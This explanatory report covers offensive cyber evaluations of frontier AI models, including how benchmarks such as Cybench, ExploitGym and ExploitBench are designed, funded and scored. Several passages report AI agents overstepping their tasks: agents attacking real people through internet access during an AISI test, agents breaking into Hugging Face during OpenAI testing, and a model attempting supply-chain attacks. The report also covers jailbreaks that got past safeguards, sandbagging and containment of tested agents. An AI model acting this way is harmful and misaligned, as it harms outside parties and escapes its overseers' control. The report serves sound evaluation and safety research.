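# Cyber capability tests for frontier AI models: who designs them, how they are validated, and what their scores can show

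## What an offensive cyber evaluation is, and the questions it does not answer

An offensive cyber evaluation is a test in which an AI model tries to break into a computer system that the testers set up for the purpose. The testers record whether the model gets in, how far it goes, and how much time and computing it uses. Companies that develop frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day) run these tests, as do university groups, specialist security firms and governments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time its *Frontier AI Trends Report* appeared in December 2025.

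Most of these tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when it tries. Readers often want to know something else, usually whether the model is safe to release, and they often treat the capability score as the answer.

### One task, from prompt to score

Suppose a tester writes a small web application for an imaginary library, where members log in to see the books they have borrowed. The tester deliberately leaves one mistake in the code, so the application checks that a visitor has logged in but not whose page they request. A mistake that lets someone do what the designer meant to forbid is called a vulnerability. An exploit is the input or program that uses a vulnerability to cause a breach. Here, it would be a single request from an ordinary member for the librarian's page.

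The tester puts a line of random characters, called the flag, on the librarian's page. An ordinary member should never see it, so a model that submits the flag has presumably exploited the missing check. This format, capture the flag (CTF), comes from contests between human teams. According to *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Yan's practitioner overview of the field, the public benchmark Cybench takes all 40 of its tasks from four such contests, and the fastest human team took from 2 minutes to 25 hours, depending on the task.

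The library application runs in a container, which packages a program with everything it needs and isolates it from other programs on the same machine. A tester can delete the container after each attempt and start a fresh copy, so every attempt begins from the same state. The isolation is limited because a container normally shares the core of the host's operating system.

A language model on its own only produces text. Software called an agent scaffold lets it act. The scaffold runs each command the model writes, returns the output to the model, and keeps some memory of earlier exchanges. In the original Cybench set-up, that memory held the first prompt and the last three exchanges, and the scaffold stopped the agent after 15 steps.

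The prompt for the library task might give the application's address, a test account and one instruction, to find the flag. The agent logs in, looks around, forms a guess about the missing check, tries it, and finds an odd string on the page that comes back. It submits the string to the grader, a small program that compares it with the stored answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The tester resets the container and repeats the attempt. If the agent succeeds six times in ten, its success rate on the task is 60%, and an average over many tasks gives the benchmark's score. (Ten attempts per task was AISI's usual number in the Trends Report.)

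That 60% depends a good deal on the tester's choices. The tester could have described the mistake in the prompt, as a public security notice would, or withheld even the source code. The scaffold can matter more than either. Yan recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 captured critical assets in 3 of 40 simulated networks with one scaffold and in 37 with another. A score therefore describes a model, a scaffold and a set of conditions together, although headlines usually attribute it to the model alone.

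The 1 or 0 also records only the outcome. An agent that stumbled on a forgotten copy of the flag would get the same mark as one that found the vulnerability, so some benchmarks add a judge (a model or person) to read the record of the run. Similarly, an agent that found the vulnerability but failed to exploit it would get the same 0 as one that never noticed it. Some testers award partial credit for completing stages of the task.

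The library application could also sit on the outermost machine of an office network, with staff computers behind it, then a file server, then the machine that administers everybody's accounts. A simulated network like this, in which an attack must go through many steps, is called a cyber range. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, argues that evaluators will miss emerging risks unless they routinely test models under conditions that keep the end-to-end structure of a real attack, as ranges do. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. AISI reported that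 a later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

### Why developers and governments run these tests

One reason to run these evaluations is to track progress. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a human would need. In late 2023 the best models solved fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with less than a year in the field. Two years later the best models solved 50%. AISI also estimates the length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would take. In the Trends Report that length was doubling roughly every eight months; by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, drew on AISI's research when he told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "tipping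 point".

Testers also compare models. The evaluation firm Irregular ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same suites. On the suite that uses real software and hardware, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that scores rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" tier. Such comparisons are sound because both models face the same tasks. Comparing scores from different benchmarks is much less reliable because, as the literature review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out, the kind of task, the scaffold and the definition of success all differ. AISI has also used comparisons to estimate how far open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, trail the leading closed ones. It judged DeepSeek's V4-Pro comparable in cyber ability to a closed model released five months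 earlier.

The use of these evaluations with the most direct consequences is deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has committed in its safety framework to add safeguards. Developers could instead base thresholds on training compute, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, or on risk itself, which is the main concern but can't be estimated reliably. Most have settled on capability as a compromise, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which the large developers belong.

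Most of its members' cyber thresholds concern either uplift, meaning whether a model would significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or autonomy, meaning whether a model could carry out an attack from start to finish with no human involved. A cyber range provides fairly direct evidence about autonomy but much less about uplift. The natural test for uplift is a controlled trial in which some people attempt security tasks with the model's help, others use a search engine or whatever else they would have used, and researchers compare the two groups.

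Even a well-chosen test rarely settles whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum recommends deciding on cumulative evidence from several evaluations, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. The thresholds also use words such as "significant", which leave a lot to the developer's judgment. The finding can also be inconclusive, as when OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached the highest level.

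### Four questions that a single score cannot answer

A capability score often stands in for answers to three other questions, each of which needs a test of its own.

| Question | Test that bears on it | What testers count |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: what can the model do when it tries? | CTF tasks and cyber ranges, with misuse filters off | Flags, steps, success rates |
| Propensity: what does it tend to do unasked? | Ordinary or tightly bounded jobs that leave room to overstep | Runs in which the agent oversteps |
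| Safeguards: do the misuse filters hold? | Forbidden requests, plain and disguised | Share of refusals, or hours an expert needs to get through |
| Containment: does the test environment hold? | Security review of the testers' own infrastructure, and live monitoring | Weak points, and any contact with the outside |

Zero Energy, AISI's most demanding range so far, is a good example because its capability result is so clear. It simulates the network of a fictional research company, with much stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of completed runs as 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

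The models attacked Zero Energy because AISI told them to, so their success does not show their propensity to attack, meaning whether they would attack anything while doing a job that did not call for it. To measure propensity, a tester has to give the agent a different job, leave it an opportunity to overstep, and see how often it does. The Trends Report makes the same distinction for sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. Models could sandbag when a prompt told them to, but AISI had not, by then, caught any doing so unprompted. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of exploit-writing, and separate independent tests found it going beyond the scope of its tasks, as Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post on a security vendor's blog. Nobody could have inferred the overstepping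 from the perfect score, and a weak model might also overstep constantly but fail each time.

Propensity can also distort the capability measurement. The method assumes that the model performs as well as it can, so a model that refuses or sandbags can get the same low score as one that lacks the capability.

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns that the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards active, as they are for the public. Testers disable safeguards because a refusal would hide the ability they want to measure. They test the safeguards separately, by sending requests that the model ought to refuse, including disguised ones known as jailbreaks. On its own set of cyber jailbreaks, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also the better attacker of the two, but neither result could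 have been inferred from the other. Across many models, AISI found almost no relation between general capability and resistance to jailbreaks (an R² of 0.097, which means that capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation). That analysis used a general science test rather than a cyber one, so it is only indirect evidence here. AISI's explanation is that safeguards are about as strong as the effort a company puts into them, and this ought to apply to cyber too.

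A refusal rate does not show how well a model resists a determined attacker, who needs only one successful way to disguise a forbidden request. In every system it tested through the end of 2025, AISI found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of forbidden requests.

Containment is the question of whether the technical limits in the testers' infrastructure stop the agent from affecting anything outside the test. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs they used it on real targets. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming most of its work: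 tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of runs, and a rethink of how it designs tests and their environments. The scores would not have exposed the problem, because a grader that checks a flag returns the same 1 whether or not the agent stayed inside the test.

Zero Energy ran without internet access, a containment decision that has no bearing on the score. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture, but the finished network still contained a configuration error that gave the models more access at the start than intended. This should make people wary of taking any environment on trust. The error was inside the simulated network, but a similar error at the outer boundary would have been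 a containment failure, and a careful design document would not have prevented it.

### Two misuses

One recurring misuse of these evaluations is to rely on the test environment as containment. Testers build containers and simulated networks mainly to make the task well defined and repeatable, so that each run has the same target, starting state and tools. People then tend to treat these environments as secure, even though the agent is being tested because someone suspects it is good at breaking through security. Containing a weaker model for a year is poor evidence that an environment will contain a stronger one. Containment failed in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

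The other is to cite a score as safety assurance, a justified claim that a system, as deployed, will not cause a stated harm. Low scores are the most likely to be cited this way. *PACEbench* (October 2025) tested seven frontier models on simulated attacks of increasing realism, using its own agent, and concluded that current models "do not yet pose a generalized cyber offense threat". The paper limited this conclusion to current models and offered the scores as a baseline for later comparison. The conclusion may well have been right about those seven models with that agent. Half a year later, Mythos Preview was completing simulated corporate attacks, and anyone who had taken the PACEbench result as evidence of safety was relying on scores from older models.

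A success is also stronger evidence than a failure. An agent that solves a task by legitimate means has the ability, at least under those conditions, but when an agent fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a poor scaffold or stopped too early. In its factsheet on the Trends Report (2025), the UK government promises a picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do", but the evidence for "cannot" is much weaker than the evidence for "can". AISI called even its Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

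People also read too much into high scores. The simulated company had no human defenders, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. In April, after the Mythos Preview test, AISI had said that it could not tell whether that model would succeed against well-defended systems. That uncertainty reflected a gap in the testing and was not evidence that the model would fail against such systems.

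## Who designs the tests, and who supplies money, models and review

University groups have published most of the best-known offensive cyber benchmarks. AISI, specialist companies such as Irregular and the AI developers' own teams design others, and they usually publish less of their material. Few of these designers work alone. A university can build hundreds of tasks but lack access to the model of most interest, while the company that owns the model may want an outside group to test it. Many published results therefore come from an exchange between the two, and its terms affect how far readers can trust the results.

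### The university groups

Two of the benchmarks come from Stanford, and Andy Zhang is the first author of both. One is Cybench, the set of 40 contest tasks. The other is *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, which uses 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had earned someone a bug bounty (a reward for reporting a vulnerability) of between $10 and $30,485. For each flaw, the team had to get the system running, reproduce the flaw, write a working exploit, and check or write a fix, and co-authors reviewed one another's code. The paper has 34 authors, and the labor involved helps explain why benchmarks built by hand stay small.

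New York University's NYU CTF offers 200 contest tasks as an open dataset. Zhun Wang, Dawn Song and four colleagues at UC Berkeley designed CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. Their paper, *CyberGym* (2025), argues that earlier security benchmarks had at most 200 tasks because they depended on manual work or brittle sources, and that results from so few tasks can be unstable.

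*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known bugs in a single piece of software, V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It recorded how far each model got towards running code of its own choosing. Seunghyun Lee is at Carnegie Mellon University. David Brumley is a professor there and also works for Bugcrowd, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject.

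### How ExploitGym came about

CyberGym asked agents to trigger a known vulnerability, which is much easier than turning one into an attack. Early in 2026, two groups separately set out to test the harder skill. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), one was at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, where Nico Schiller worked. In early February, after discussions with Google researchers, his advisor suggested testing how well frontier models could write exploits. Schiller had begun a prototype when one of CyberGym's authors came to the institute to give a talk. The two sides discussed their work, and Schiller learned that the Berkeley team was planning a very similar evaluation.

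The two efforts merged into one project. Berkeley's Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence centre led it, and researchers at UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University also joined. The preprint is dated 11 May 2026, so the work took about three months.

Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built the 898 tasks in *ExploitGym* quickly, partly by reusing other people's work. They took most of their tasks on ordinary programs from the CyberGym collection. Much of the rest came from programmes that Google runs to find bugs, or reward people for finding them, in open-source software, in V8 and in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). Google had in effect supplied much of the raw material before any of its staff became co-authors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote some of the inputs that trigger the bugs, and people then checked them.

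Sixteen people signed the paper. Nine were at the four academic institutions, and seven worked for companies whose models the paper tests:

- UC Berkeley: Zhun Wang, Jingxuan He and Dawn Song
- Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy: Nico Schiller, Srijiith Sesha Narayana and Thorsten Holz
- UC Santa Barbara: Hongwei Li and Wenbo Guo
- Arizona State University: Yan Shoshitaishvili
- Google: Elie Bursztein, Luca Invernizzi and Kurt Thomas
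- Anthropic: Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini
- OpenAI: Xiangyu Qi and Eric Wallace

Some of these researchers have worked on several projects. Song also co-wrote BountyBench and CyberGym. Shoshitaishvili and NYU CTF's Brendan Dolan-Gavitt both helped build ARVO, a collection of reproducible bugs that CyberGym draws on. Shared people and data explain some of the speed. They also mean that an error in an old collection could turn up in several benchmarks that look independent.

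### What the companies did for ExploitGym

According to a note on the paper's first page, the academic authors designed the benchmark and the experimental method, while the industry partners gave feedback on the design, arranged access to their models and helped run some of the experiments.

Feedback on the design is the vaguest item, and it could matter commercially because design choices affect how the companies' models compare. With standard defences switched off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. When the researchers switched the defences on and reran the tasks each model had solved, the counts fell to 45 and 21, a much wider relative gap. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes against 12, so a benchmark made only of kernel tasks would have ranked it first. Nothing suggests that anybody steered these choices, but their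 effect on the results makes it important to know who made them, and the note makes clear who did.

Wang and colleagues ran the experiments under OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for approved security researchers, which turn off the filters that normally block such requests. When they also tried GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's default filters on, the filters stopped every attempt, 88.2% of them before the agent had used any tools, so an outside team without special access would have learned almost nothing about the model.

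The help with running experiments is the most open to question. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, states that the company itself ran the trials of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and that all models received identical prompts. Nasr and Carlini co-wrote both this post and the ExploitGym paper. The ExploitGym paper describes one exception, an additional instruction file for Mythos Preview, but how much the file helped is unknown. Because of cost, according to the paper, only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview got a longer trial of six hours per task. Anthropic's own coding agent was the sole judge of their successes.

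The best result on ExploitGym came from a model that its own developer ran, with a slightly different prompt. The result may well be correct, since OpenAI and Google also had co-authors on the paper and had good reason to object to an unfair comparison. But a reader who saw only the note about "select experiments" would probably not guess that they included this one.

### API credits and ExploitBench

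Brumley has described ExploitBench as a response to hype. Some articles claimed that Mythos Preview meant the end of human application security, others that it was overrated, and he wanted data. An average attempt with Mythos Preview cost $204 in the main set-up and $299 in a second set-up that nudged the model when it stalled. Three attempts at each of 41 bugs in both set-ups would have cost about $62,000 for this model alone. At the paper's average costs, the whole study would have cost roughly $108,000, about three quarters of it for Anthropic's four models.

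Anthropic contributed API credits, which gave Lee and Brumley free use of its models. It also gave them access to Mythos Preview, which was closed to the public at the time, under a collaboration agreement. Lee and Brumley disclose the credits and say that they conducted all the experiments and that Anthropic had "no involvement in the measurements themselves".

Anthropic gave a different account a week after the preprint appeared. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models on ExploitBench and passed the results and transcripts to the two authors, who verified them. The statements could be compatible if "measurements" meant only the grading, but the claim about conducting all the experiments is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. The paper reports that the Claude models had five attempts at each bug, of which the main results use three, while every other model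 had three. This difference fits Anthropic's account but doesn't prove it.

The preprint reports an automated check for cheating over 615 runs in the main set-up. Nine models at 123 runs each would make 1,107 runs, and the five models from other companies would account for exactly 615. The match could be a coincidence, or the figure could be left over from an earlier draft. If it is neither, the published figures on attempted cheating leave out the model that did best.

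Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Lee and Brumley released transcripts only for public models. The benchmark's design offers some protection, because a program grades each exploit by running it, without a judge, and the same exploit gets the same score whoever submits it. Anyone with the exploit files can therefore check the score, but they can't use the files to check how the model arrived at the exploit, for instance whether it had help.

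Brumley's other employer, Bugcrowd, also has a stake. It builds training environments in which AI models practise finding, exploiting and fixing vulnerabilities, and its customers include some of the leading AI labs. Its announcement of ExploitBench also advertised the company, with the line "Bugcrowd builds the curriculum to climb it." In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, a talk he gave as Bugcrowd's Chief AI and Science Officer, Brumley (2026) argued for training on reproducible targets with graders that recognise deeper exploitation skills, which is close to what ExploitBench offers.

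A company that sells training environments benefits when labs want to improve their scores on its own test. This isn't improper, and people who build such environments for a living are likely to know how models cheat. Lee and Brumley point out that the same environment can be used for both training and evaluation, and they hold none of their bugs back from training. A later model's high score might partly reflect practice on these 41 bugs or very similar ones.

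The announcement also reports more dramatic results than the paper. Bugcrowd wrote that GPT-5.5 got past V8's sandbox, the barrier that confines an attack to one part of memory, on around 50% of the vulnerabilities. In the paper, it did so on 2 of 41 in the main set-up and on 1 in each of the others. The paper's figure near 50% is for the 20 to 22 bugs on which GPT-5.5, with coaching or with OpenAI's own scaffold, built working tools inside the sandbox. Perhaps somebody confused the two figures. Anthropic's researchers, who had seen the public leaderboard, named Mythos Preview as the only tested model that could reliably escape the sandbox. When a company's announcement and the paper disagree like this, the paper is the one to cite.

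### Government, evaluation firms and in-house teams

As a government body, AISI has no model to sell, and it builds many of its own tasks, sometimes with outside help, as with the Zero Energy range. Its independence from developers is limited, since it needed OpenAI's cooperation to test OpenAI's models on that range with their safeguards disabled.

AISI also withholds the details of its high-risk tasks because they might help an attacker. Secrecy helps measurement too, because developers can't train on tasks they have never seen. But outside researchers can't check the tasks for mistakes, and have to rely on AISI and whoever it invites to find them. In its Trends Report, AISI chose to describe general trends rather than compare particular models or developers. It has since published results for named models, which are much more useful to someone who has to make a decision about one of them.

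Irregular's newest suite tests models on real phones, routers, databases and other software, with no planted vulnerability and no hint about where to look. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes six months of work on the suite so far and racks of devices that the company must reset between runs. Few university groups could keep that up for long. Irregular also says that models have already found previously unknown vulnerabilities in these systems, which it is reporting to the vendors. Publishing the solutions before the vendors fix the vulnerabilities would give attackers a working method, so some secrecy is unavoidable here too.

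The public can't repeat the test later, even in principle, because vendors patch their products and researchers publish new techniques, which can make a challenge harder or easier within months. Irregular accepts comparisons only between models it tested on the same version of the suite at the same time. This rule is sensible, but it means only Irregular can produce a valid comparison.

AI developers are the obvious market for such a suite. A firm that sells tests to the companies whose models it examines has a conflict of interest like that of a credit-rating agency, which is chosen and paid by the companies it rates, and it may lose customers if its results embarrass them. Irregular judges success by whether a model finds a hidden flag, so an evaluator can't easily shade that result in a customer's favour. The company has more discretion in choosing the challenges, sorting them into difficulty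 bands and crediting partial progress, all of which involve expert judgment. It also benefits if people believe that older benchmarks are no longer hard enough. That belief is probably correct, since Anthropic made the same complaint when it first tested Mythos Preview.

Developers' own teams have the best access to their models. They can test a model long before release, with the filters off, and spend as much as they choose. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it first had the model look for new vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, because it knew of no public exploit benchmark that was hard enough. Anthropic also developed a benchmark, SCONE-bench, with the research training programme MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. In SCONE-bench, models try to steal funds from smart contracts (programs that hold money on a blockchain) in a local simulation, and the score is the value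 of what they take.

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took $35 million on a version with 12 contracts, about 75% more than the next best model. All the models in that comparison were Anthropic's, but the company published the dataset and the software for running it, so anyone can now test a competitor's model. Publishing them is the most convincing way for an in-house team to answer the objection that it designed, ran and marked its own test and announced the result.

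### Should developers be involved?

Working with Anthropic allowed Lee and Brumley to test Mythos Preview. In their main set-up, it ran code of its own choosing on 18 of the 41 bugs, while no public model did so on any of them under the same limits. Without the Mythos Preview results, they might have concluded that the task was too hard for AI, or impossible within the 300 steps they allowed. Anthropic expected models of that level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, so a study confined to public models would have been badly out of date soon after people began to rely on it.

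Developers also supply money and employ some of the people who know the subject best. Running GPT-5.5 once through ExploitGym's 898 tasks costs about $31,000 at the average cost the paper reports. A rule that kept developers out of public benchmarks would leave the field with tests of older models and whatever developers chose to announce about new ones.

A developer that controls access to a model decides who may test it, when, and on what terms. Evaluators who hope to test the developer's next model therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Differences in access can also make comparisons uneven. ExploitBench compared an unreleased Anthropic model with eight models that were already on sale. Lee and Brumley state this plainly, but people reading a leaderboard can easily forget it. Other companies may also have had stronger models that nobody outside had seen.

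It is also hard to know whether a developer benefits more from a high score or a low one. A high score advertises the model and supports a decision to restrict it, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview, but a low score helps the company stay under a capability threshold and avoid the safeguards required above it. Readers therefore can't simply adjust the score downward, as they might with a carmaker's fuel economy claims.

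Peer review helps only a little. NYU CTF, Cybench and CyberGym were all reviewed at major machine-learning conferences, and ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, is in the NeurIPS 2026 programme. Referees can question the tasks and the statistics, but they could not rerun a model that the public had no access to.

The case for developer involvement seems stronger for access and money than for running the tests. An academic team can accept credits, and even technical help, and still run the model itself through the developer's interface. If the developer insists on running an unreleased model in-house, the team could at least say so next to the score and repeat a sample of the runs once it can. ExploitGym's paper marks the results obtained "in collaboration with Anthropic" beneath its main table, but mentions only later, in its discussion of the judges, that Anthropic ran those experiments.

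Recording who runs each test also helps show who is responsible when something goes wrong. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them internally on ExploitGym with their production safeguards off. The incident put the benchmark in the headlines, according to Decipher. The academics had designed the tasks, but OpenAI had chosen the models, the safeguards and the environment. Designers have little control over how carefully others use a benchmark once it is available to them.

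The table lists the tests by designer. "None identified" means only that the source of support is unclear; somebody always pays.

| Designer | Test | Source of funds or access | Are the tasks public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Cybench | None identified | Yes |
| Stanford, with Dawn Song of Berkeley | BountyBench | None identified | Drawn from open-source systems with bug bounties |
| New York University | NYU CTF | None identified | Yes, as an open dataset |
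| UC Berkeley | CyberGym | None identified | Drawn from past bugs in open-source software |
| UC Berkeley, Max Planck, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State, with co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | ExploitGym | Access to models from the companies; Anthropic ran two of its own | Drawn from public, patched bugs |
| Carnegie Mellon and Bugcrowd | ExploitBench | API credits and an unreleased model from Anthropic | Yes, but transcripts for public models only |
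| AISI | Cyber task sets; The Last Ones and Zero Energy ranges | UK government; developers' cooperation for safeguards-off runs | Details of high-risk tasks withheld |
| Irregular | FrontierCyber | Commercial; tests developers' models, including OpenAI's | Selected examples described |
| Anthropic, with MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program | SCONE-bench | Anthropic's own models and programmes | Yes, with the software to run them |

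## Choosing the tasks and the environment

The designer of a cyber test has to decide where the vulnerability comes from, what to tell the model about it, how large an environment to build, whether to leave the usual defences on, and what counts as success. These decisions can affect a score as much as the choice of model. ExploitGym and ExploitBench both include bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. Claude Mythos Preview used 18 of ExploitBench's 41 bugs (44%) to run its own code, but solved only 38 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 tasks (21%). One would expect a higher score on ExploitGym, because it switched off V8's main defences for that run and ExploitBench left them on.

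Differences in design probably explain most of the gap. Lee and Brumley gave the model the official fix for each bug and counted the best of three attempts. They also took their bugs from a tracker of V8 exploits, according to Cheng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues collected ExploitGym's V8 bugs more widely, withheld the fix, and allowed a single attempt of two hours.

### Five choices

Designers first choose where the vulnerability comes from, because that limits their other choices. They can write a small vulnerable program, reuse a flaw that was found and fixed in real software, plant a new flaw in real software, or give the model a current system and let it look for flaws. A purpose-written program is easy to make and has a known solution, but it may look little like software that people use. A past flaw comes from real code, and the official fix confirms what was wrong, but a model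 may have read about it in training. A newly planted flaw can't be in the training data, though it reflects the designer's idea of what a mistake looks like. A current system puts the model in an attacker's position, but nobody knows in advance whether the task is possible.

Designers can mix these sources. The web half of *AgentCyberRange* has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. Of these, 56 were already public, 18 were real but undisclosed, and the Fudan team planted the other 36. The team put the planted flaws behind ordinary working pages, so an agent has to explore an application before it can find them.

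The designer then decides how much to tell the model. *CyberGym* has four levels of information. At the lowest, the agent gets only the source code. The second level adds a short description of the flaw, the third adds a record of where the program fails, and the highest adds the fix. The main results come from the second level. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 3.5% with the code alone and about 9% with the description.

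Telling the model little makes sense if the test is meant to show whether it could find flaws that nobody knows about. Telling it more isolates the later skill of exploitation. A model that fails despite knowing exactly what is wrong lacks that skill, whereas a model that was told nothing may have looked in the wrong place. More information can also be realistic, because vendors publish fixes before all their users install them, and attackers study the fixes to work out how to attack users who haven't. ExploitBench copies that situation by supplying the fix but no input that triggers the bug. By default, ExploitGym supplies such an input but not the fix, so the two tests begin at different points in an attacker's work.

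A small environment, such as one program in one container, is cheap to run and quick to reset, and failures in it are fairly easy to explain. Only a large environment can test whether a model searches well. When the Fudan team studied failed runs, it found agents spending many steps on machines that had no weakness, which can't happen in a test with one target. In the team's web applications, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws that lay two interactions from the front page and 11% of those that lay six away. But when the stages of a large environment depend on one another, a run that gets stuck on the fifth machine provides no evidence about how the agent would have handled the sixth.

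Designers disagree most openly about whether to leave software defences on. These standard defences, called mitigations, make vulnerabilities harder to exploit. One common mitigation loads a program at unpredictable places in memory, so that an attacker can't know where anything is. V8's sandbox is another. Lee and Brumley argue that disabling mitigations changes the capability being measured, and they kept every deployed mitigation on.

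The case for switching the defences off is that weaker models would otherwise all score zero. With the defences off, four of the seven models in ExploitGym solved between 4 and 15 tasks each. When Wang and colleagues reran those tasks with the defences on, the four models solved none. A test with only the harder setting would have shown no difference between these models, and might have given little warning before a stronger one arrived. ExploitGym lets testers switch each defence on or off separately. This seems the best approach where the budget allows it, because the drop between the two settings also shows how much protection the defences give. The results with the defences on are still the ones to use for judging real attacks. Mythos Preview solved 45 tasks in that setting, compared with 157 with the defences off.

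Finally, designers choose what counts as success. A crash is the easiest result to check because a program can detect it automatically, but it falls far short of an attack. Capturing a flag is better evidence, and ExploitGym adds a judge to check how the agent got it. Giving credit for each stage takes more work to set up, but it provides far more information about models that fail the full task.

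### Competition puzzles: Cybench

Stanford's Cybench is the simplest case, because contest organisers had already made most of the choices. Each of its 40 tasks was a puzzle with a hidden flag that human teams had competed to find. The Stanford group could therefore be sure that a solution existed, which many later benchmarks can't guarantee. It could also use the fastest team's time as a measure of difficulty that came from people with no interest in AI models. That measure somewhat overstates human ability, since the fastest of many teams is much better than a typical professional.

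The environment is a single container, so each attempt takes few resources to run. If a model fails a task that a human team finished in 10 minutes, the result is easy to understand.

Critics mostly object that contest puzzles are unrealistic. The *CyberGym* paper describes them as idealised settings that often miss real-world complexity, and Lee and Brumley set them aside as constructed puzzles with known solutions. Players also know that a puzzle is meant to be solvable in a weekend, while someone attacking real software has no such assurance and has to decide when to give up.

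The small number of tasks matters at least as much. If a model's true success rate is p and the n tasks are a random sample, the standard error of its measured rate is √(p(1−p)/n). For a rate of 50% on Cybench's 40 tasks, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so a 95% interval covers roughly 35% to 65%. Two models could differ by ten points through luck alone. For a rate of 20% on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks, the standard error is about 1 point.

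### Past vulnerabilities: CyberGym and ExploitGym

CyberGym could reach that number because Google had, for other reasons, spent years collecting nearly everything the tasks needed. Google's OSS-Fuzz service looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for failures. It runs continuously on more than 1,000 open-source projects and has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities since 2016. For each one, it stores an input that triggers the bug and keeps testing the project until that input stops working. This provides a vulnerable version, a fixed version and a working answer.

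The Berkeley team still had to find the exact fix. OSS-Fuzz picks up project changes once a day, so the fix had to be among a single day's changes. The team ran the stored input on a version halfway through them, discarded the half that could not contain the fix, and repeated this until one change remained. It then used GPT-4.1 to turn the programmer's note on that change into a description of the flaw.

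Many of these notes were too vague or covered several fixes at once. GPT-4.1 sorted them, guided by examples from people, and the team discarded the bad ones. People checked 300 of the tasks and found that the filter's precision was 96%. If that rate holds for all 1,507 tasks, about 60 have a poor description, and some of those may be nearly impossible to solve. The team also reran every stored input and removed duplicates.

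In a typical task, the agent gets a description of about 24 words and a codebase of 1,117 files and 387,491 lines, in which the fix changed 7 lines (all medians). It has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. The programs contain extra checks, called sanitizers, that stop them at the first illegal use of memory, so even subtle errors cause a crash. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that crashing one version but not the other does not show which defect caused the crash.

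Relying on sanitizers made it practical to build and grade so many tasks, but it also limited CyberGym to memory errors, almost all in C and C++ programs. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well a model can attack websites or spot a missing login check.

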